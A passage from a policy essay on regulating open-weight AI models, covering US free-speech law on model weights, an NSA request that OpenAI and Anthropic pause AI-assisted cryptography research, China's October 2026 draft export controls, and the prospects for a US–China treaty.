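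How much the government would have to prove depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at what people say. Such a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech but are aimed at something else. These laws must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. If a law doesn't involve speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it.

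The most useful precedent for the government may be *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hackers' magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code could be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok, mainly because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Judges appear to give Congress some room on national security when its reason for a law is unrelated to anyone's message.

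On these precedents, a limit on hacking ability would be fairly easy to defend, since attack code harms people by running. A limit on biological knowledge would be harder to defend, because a model that explains why an experiment failed is giving someone information, which is much closer to what a textbook does. Supporters of restrictions therefore have a weaker legal case in biology, where limiting downloads would probably prevent more harm than in hacking. They would do best to define the danger by measured ability, such as how much a model raises a novice's success rate in a laboratory, rather than by subject. A standard that tested a model's ideology would be very hard to defend under any of these decisions.

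Substitute models would make a restriction harder to defend in court as well as less effective in practice. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that its rule would reduce a real harm. A developer would surely point out that people could download a Chinese model nearly as capable. The government could answer that a delay of several months has value if defenders use the time, but it would need evidence that they were using it.

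The Supreme Court set out the procedure for lawful licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must quickly go to court and prove the case there. Any ban before the ruling must be brief, and the judge must decide promptly. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked such limits.

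A licensing law for weights would therefore need a published standard that developers could apply to their own models, such as a score on a named test with the model's safeguards removed. The regulator would need a deadline, perhaps 30 or 60 days, after which the developer could publish unless the government had gone to court. The government would have the burden of proving the danger. Judges could examine classified evidence in private, as they already do in other cases.

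Anthropic's draft comes closest to this procedure, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge before blocking anything. The SAFE AI announcement promises due process without giving details. MONITOR would be most vulnerable to a court challenge if it simply gave legal force to the current federal framework, because that framework's test is classified and, as Conner found in October, its coverage is unclear. Such secrecy would be a weakness even if weights were not speech, since courts can also overturn arbitrary agency decisions.

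The drawback of these safeguards is that a judge who was unsure would have to let a release go ahead, whereas Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" reasoning would favor the government in cases of doubt. A reasonable compromise would be to let the regulator impose a short automatic pause when a model fails a test, and then require full proof in court.

### The cryptography request

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examines licensing models and the more drastic idea of classifying AI research, and finds that the Constitution significantly limits both, even where the risks might be catastrophic. Classification would be harder to defend because a research paper is undoubtedly speech. In December 2026 the government had a chance to test how far it could restrict dangerous findings without any such law.

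OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that their models had helped them find. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA also publicly urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

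The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The government got much of the secrecy it wanted but, as far as the statement shows, the companies did not pause the work.

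The NSA asked the two companies to pause research, but it probably could not have forced them to. The born-secret rule covers only nuclear information. The Commerce Department might have tried another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, since both companies employ foreign researchers, but that would have rested on the same doubtful reading of export law. An order not to publish the findings would have been a prior restraint on plain speech. The request to pause research was legally different from such an order, and the companies had reason to take it seriously because they depended on the government's goodwill.

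Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, objected in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured disclosing discoveries carefully but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong against a pause, which would leave defenders knowing less while everyone else carried on, but weaker against keeping a particular attack secret while people replace the system it breaks, which she does not seem to oppose. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and can gain from a weakness nobody else knows about.

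Cryptography has two good examples of how long such secrets last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented it again four years later. IBM kept its secret, an attack called differential cryptanalysis, for longer. Its engineers knew about the attack by 1974, designed the American government's standard cipher to withstand it, and kept quiet after talks with the NSA. Outsiders did not publish the method until about 1990. The secrecy did little harm to the cipher's users in the meantime, because the cipher was already designed to withstand the attack.

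Those rediscoveries depended on clever people happening to work on the same problem. A model makes rediscovery easier, because anyone with the same weights and enough computing power can give it the same problem. Withholding an AI-generated finding therefore works only while outsiders can't use the model that produced it or another as good. The two companies' new safeguards cover only their own models. Rivals also learned from news of the request that there was something to find, much as the government's lawsuit confirmed Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb.

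Commey's race between defenders and adversaries gives a rough idea of how much time secrecy would have to buy. Replacing cryptography is slow. The American standards agency published its first algorithms for resisting quantum computers in August 2024 and plans to retire the older ones only by 2035. If an organisation takes five years on average to replace a broken method, its rate is m = 0.2, and with no time limit its chance of finishing before adversaries rediscover the attack is m/(m + s):

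| Average time to rediscovery | s | Chance of replacement in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's lag for hacking | 2.18 | 0.08 |
| 4 years, as for RSA | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 16 years, as for differential cryptanalysis | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The shortest time is probably too pessimistic. AISI's tests used problems with known answers, and finding a new attack on a cipher may take a stronger model, far more computing power or luck. But a determined government may record encrypted messages today and read them once it has the attack, so even the chance of 0.44 is too generous for secrets that must be kept for ten years.

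Secrecy would help most if the organisations with the most to lose replaced the broken method first. A bank that did so in six months, instead of five years, would have a 48 per cent chance of finishing in time even if rediscovery took only 5.5 months on average. But the bank would need to know which method to replace, and every engineer it told would also know which method to attack with a downloaded model.

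## July–December 2026: China's policy and the prospects for international control

American laws bind American developers, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index in July, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models.

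The US and Chinese governments would both have to restrict open-weight models to delay them by much. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, people could still download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese government had kept all Chinese models private, the best open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, which was about twelve weeks further behind the best hosted models than Kimi was.

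### Mixed signals from Beijing

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disputes some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a Chinese plan of 2017, before large language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

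Webster infers that Beijing did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to release, because it could have stopped the companies from publishing the weights. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems might change its mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because Chinese internet users have to verify their identity and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. When he wrote in August, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but an American developer rated a newer Chinese model much more highly in September, so that reason for leniency may not last.

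According to Webster, openness also brings Chinese start-ups attention, investors and recruits, and it may lead foreign users to buy Chinese cloud services. The start-ups are short of chips, so they would struggle to serve every customer themselves.

Officials have nevertheless discussed restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June, led by the Ministry of Commerce, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yet the heads of Chinese labs said at the Shanghai conference that nobody was pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, though they would have had little to gain by disclosing such pressure.

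In July, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. In November it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models, but, according to Bloomberg, it did not release the weights. That decision is weak evidence of government pressure, because Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and earns money by selling access through its cloud. A simpler explanation is that companies become less willing to release a model's weights once it is good enough to charge for.

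### The draft export controls of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that are either prohibited from export or "restricted", which means they need permission to leave the country. The restricted list is much longer, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated the catalogue. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November.

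The proposed prohibitions cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and high-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. They also cover AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. Restricted technologies include AI tools for finding software flaws and the core technology of the most advanced models. Nanfengchuang, a Chinese magazine, reports that a model counts as one of the most advanced if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

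The first condition uses the same number as the American rule of January 2025, but the second will probably catch more Chinese models. Many of them, including Kimi K3, use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text, which makes training much cheaper. DeepSeek V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, and it learned from 14.8 trillion word fragments:

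6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so a model several times larger could stay below it. Ten models will always meet the ranking condition, even if the tenth is harmless, and a dangerous model ranked eleventh could meet none of the three conditions.

China's commerce ministry said in its published answers to reporters (2026) that an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface receive no controlled technology. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export, but the ministry would make approval automatic where the risk is easier to control, such as on the company's own overseas cloud. American officials had treated hosted models the same way until Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June.

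Two provisions of the draft apply to open-weight models. The first would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The second would treat open-sourcing a listed AI technology for the first time as an export, but the company would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, which the ministry says should let it proceed almost as soon as it files.

| What the developer does | American rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Chinese draft, for restricted models |
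|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | No licence | No licence |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Licence, with exceptions for allied countries | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence or similar |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |

The main difference from the American published exclusion is in the third row. The Chinese draft would require government permission before publication, whereas an American company can publish without telling anyone first. The requirement would make little practical difference while permission is automatic, but officials would learn of a release before it happened and could start examining applications individually. American officials who wanted the same power would have to rewrite the exclusion and then probably defend the change against a free-speech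 challenge. Neither system can control weights after publication.

Companies could register without waiting for the final catalogue, and from 16 October they had to do so before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or letting a foreigner take control of its owner. Companies must give the recipient, country, intended use and expected price on the form, which suits a sale much better than a public release. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source release and foreign licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

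The emphasis on ownership suggests that public danger was not the only motive. Nanfengchuang traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent whose developers moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade scholar who says the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The draft catalogue also covers solar panel manufacturing, which does not pose the kind of public danger that chemical weapons do.

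Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. The model is well over the proposed size limit and is still good at hacking, even after Moonshot's filtering. Officials did not stop the release, and the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated it in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). So the proposed ban on malicious-code technology appears to target specialised tools rather than general models that can also write an attack.

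### What the talks with Washington produced

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. After Xi visited the United States, they agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start discussions on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

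If an American model broke into a Chinese company's systems during a test, American officials could use an incident channel to explain that it was an accident. But the channel does not limit what anyone may build or publish.

China officially favours more talks. In October the commerce ministry said it wanted to work with other countries, on the basis of equality and mutual respect, to prevent the uncontrolled spread of AI technology and the loss of human control over it. Five days after publishing the draft, the ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thought the United States might respond to the export controls with restrictions of its own.

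### A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The closest equivalent today is the interest China and the United States share in keeping attack tools from criminals and terrorists. The Chinese ministry warned that malicious-code technology could endanger "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained it, and American officials gave a similar reason for examining frontier models. Under a deal based on this interest, each government could keep whatever models it liked and promise only to stop its companies from publishing those above an agreed level of hacking or biological ability. Such a deal would resemble Resolution 1540 more than a disarmament treaty.

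Such a promise would be easier to verify than a promise not to enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant may stay hidden for years, whereas anyone can download a published model and test it. Yuyuan Tantian points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many governments and research groups could do it. But the test would come after the model's publication had already broken the promise. To check a model before publication, each side would need access to the other's unpublished weights or would have to trust the other's test results.

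A breach of a treaty on model weights would also damage the agreement more than a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would. If a country let one company publish a forbidden model, everybody could get it, including criminals in the other member states, whereas a country that broke the nuclear treaty would get a bomb only for itself. The nuclear treaty has lasted with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but one publisher might be enough to make a treaty on weights fail, so every country with a capable laboratory would need to join.

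The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Both have used 10²⁶ calculations, which gives them a starting point, but the DeepSeek example shows that this figure is a poor fit for models that use only some of their weights at a time. A test of ability would be more relevant, but the United States has classified its own test of hacking ability, and China cannot agree to a limit it is not allowed to see.

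Rivalry is the hardest obstacle, since the United States and China do not benefit equally from open-weight models. Chinese companies win users abroad by giving models away, while the leading American companies sell access to theirs. Beijing could easily see a ban on publishing model weights as a way to protect the American lead, much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. Its interests might change if Chinese hosted models caught up with American ones, or if someone used an open-weight model to attack a Chinese bank. Washington could offer something in return, such as looser controls on AI chips, but many American supporters of AI safety rules want those controls tightened because the chips would help China's armed forces.

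A treaty is therefore unlikely soon, though cooperation on incidents could help lead to one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Five years is about eleven times the lag AISI measured between hosted and open-weight models in hacking.

### Countries that rely on open models

Any agreement between Washington and Beijing would also affect countries that make no frontier models. Gomes expects restrictions to make poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed the risks of that dependence. If the two powers kept the best models and denied them to everyone else, other countries could object, as India did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the deal discriminates between those who have the technology and those who don't.

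In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) takes the wish for independence seriously but thinks weights alone cannot satisfy it. A country that downloads a model can keep it forever, but it still needs chips, data centres, trained engineers and, before long, a newer model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

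Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build it, without asking the country to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Some developers in Southeast Asia are already hedging similarly by building regional models on both American and Chinese ones. Sharma wants the United States to compete by offering good open models with affordable computing power and finance.

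Her argument weakens the claim that open weights guarantee independence, but hosted models are still not a good substitute, because a ministry with a downloaded model can at least keep working while it looks for another supplier. The sovereignty objection is therefore strong against a ban on all open-weight models and weaker against a limit on the few most useful to attackers, since most hospitals, schools and farms could do without those. The objection is harder to answer for people who defend a small country's networks, because they may need a model as good at hacking as the attackers'.

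Many countries without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it promised them help with civil nuclear power. China has begun to offer something comparable through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that had 29 founding signatories in July, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization's October draft promises members easier access to the technology they need for joint projects and training. An equivalent promise to countries that gave up the most capable open-weight models would have to include access that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off by letter, and no government has offered such access.
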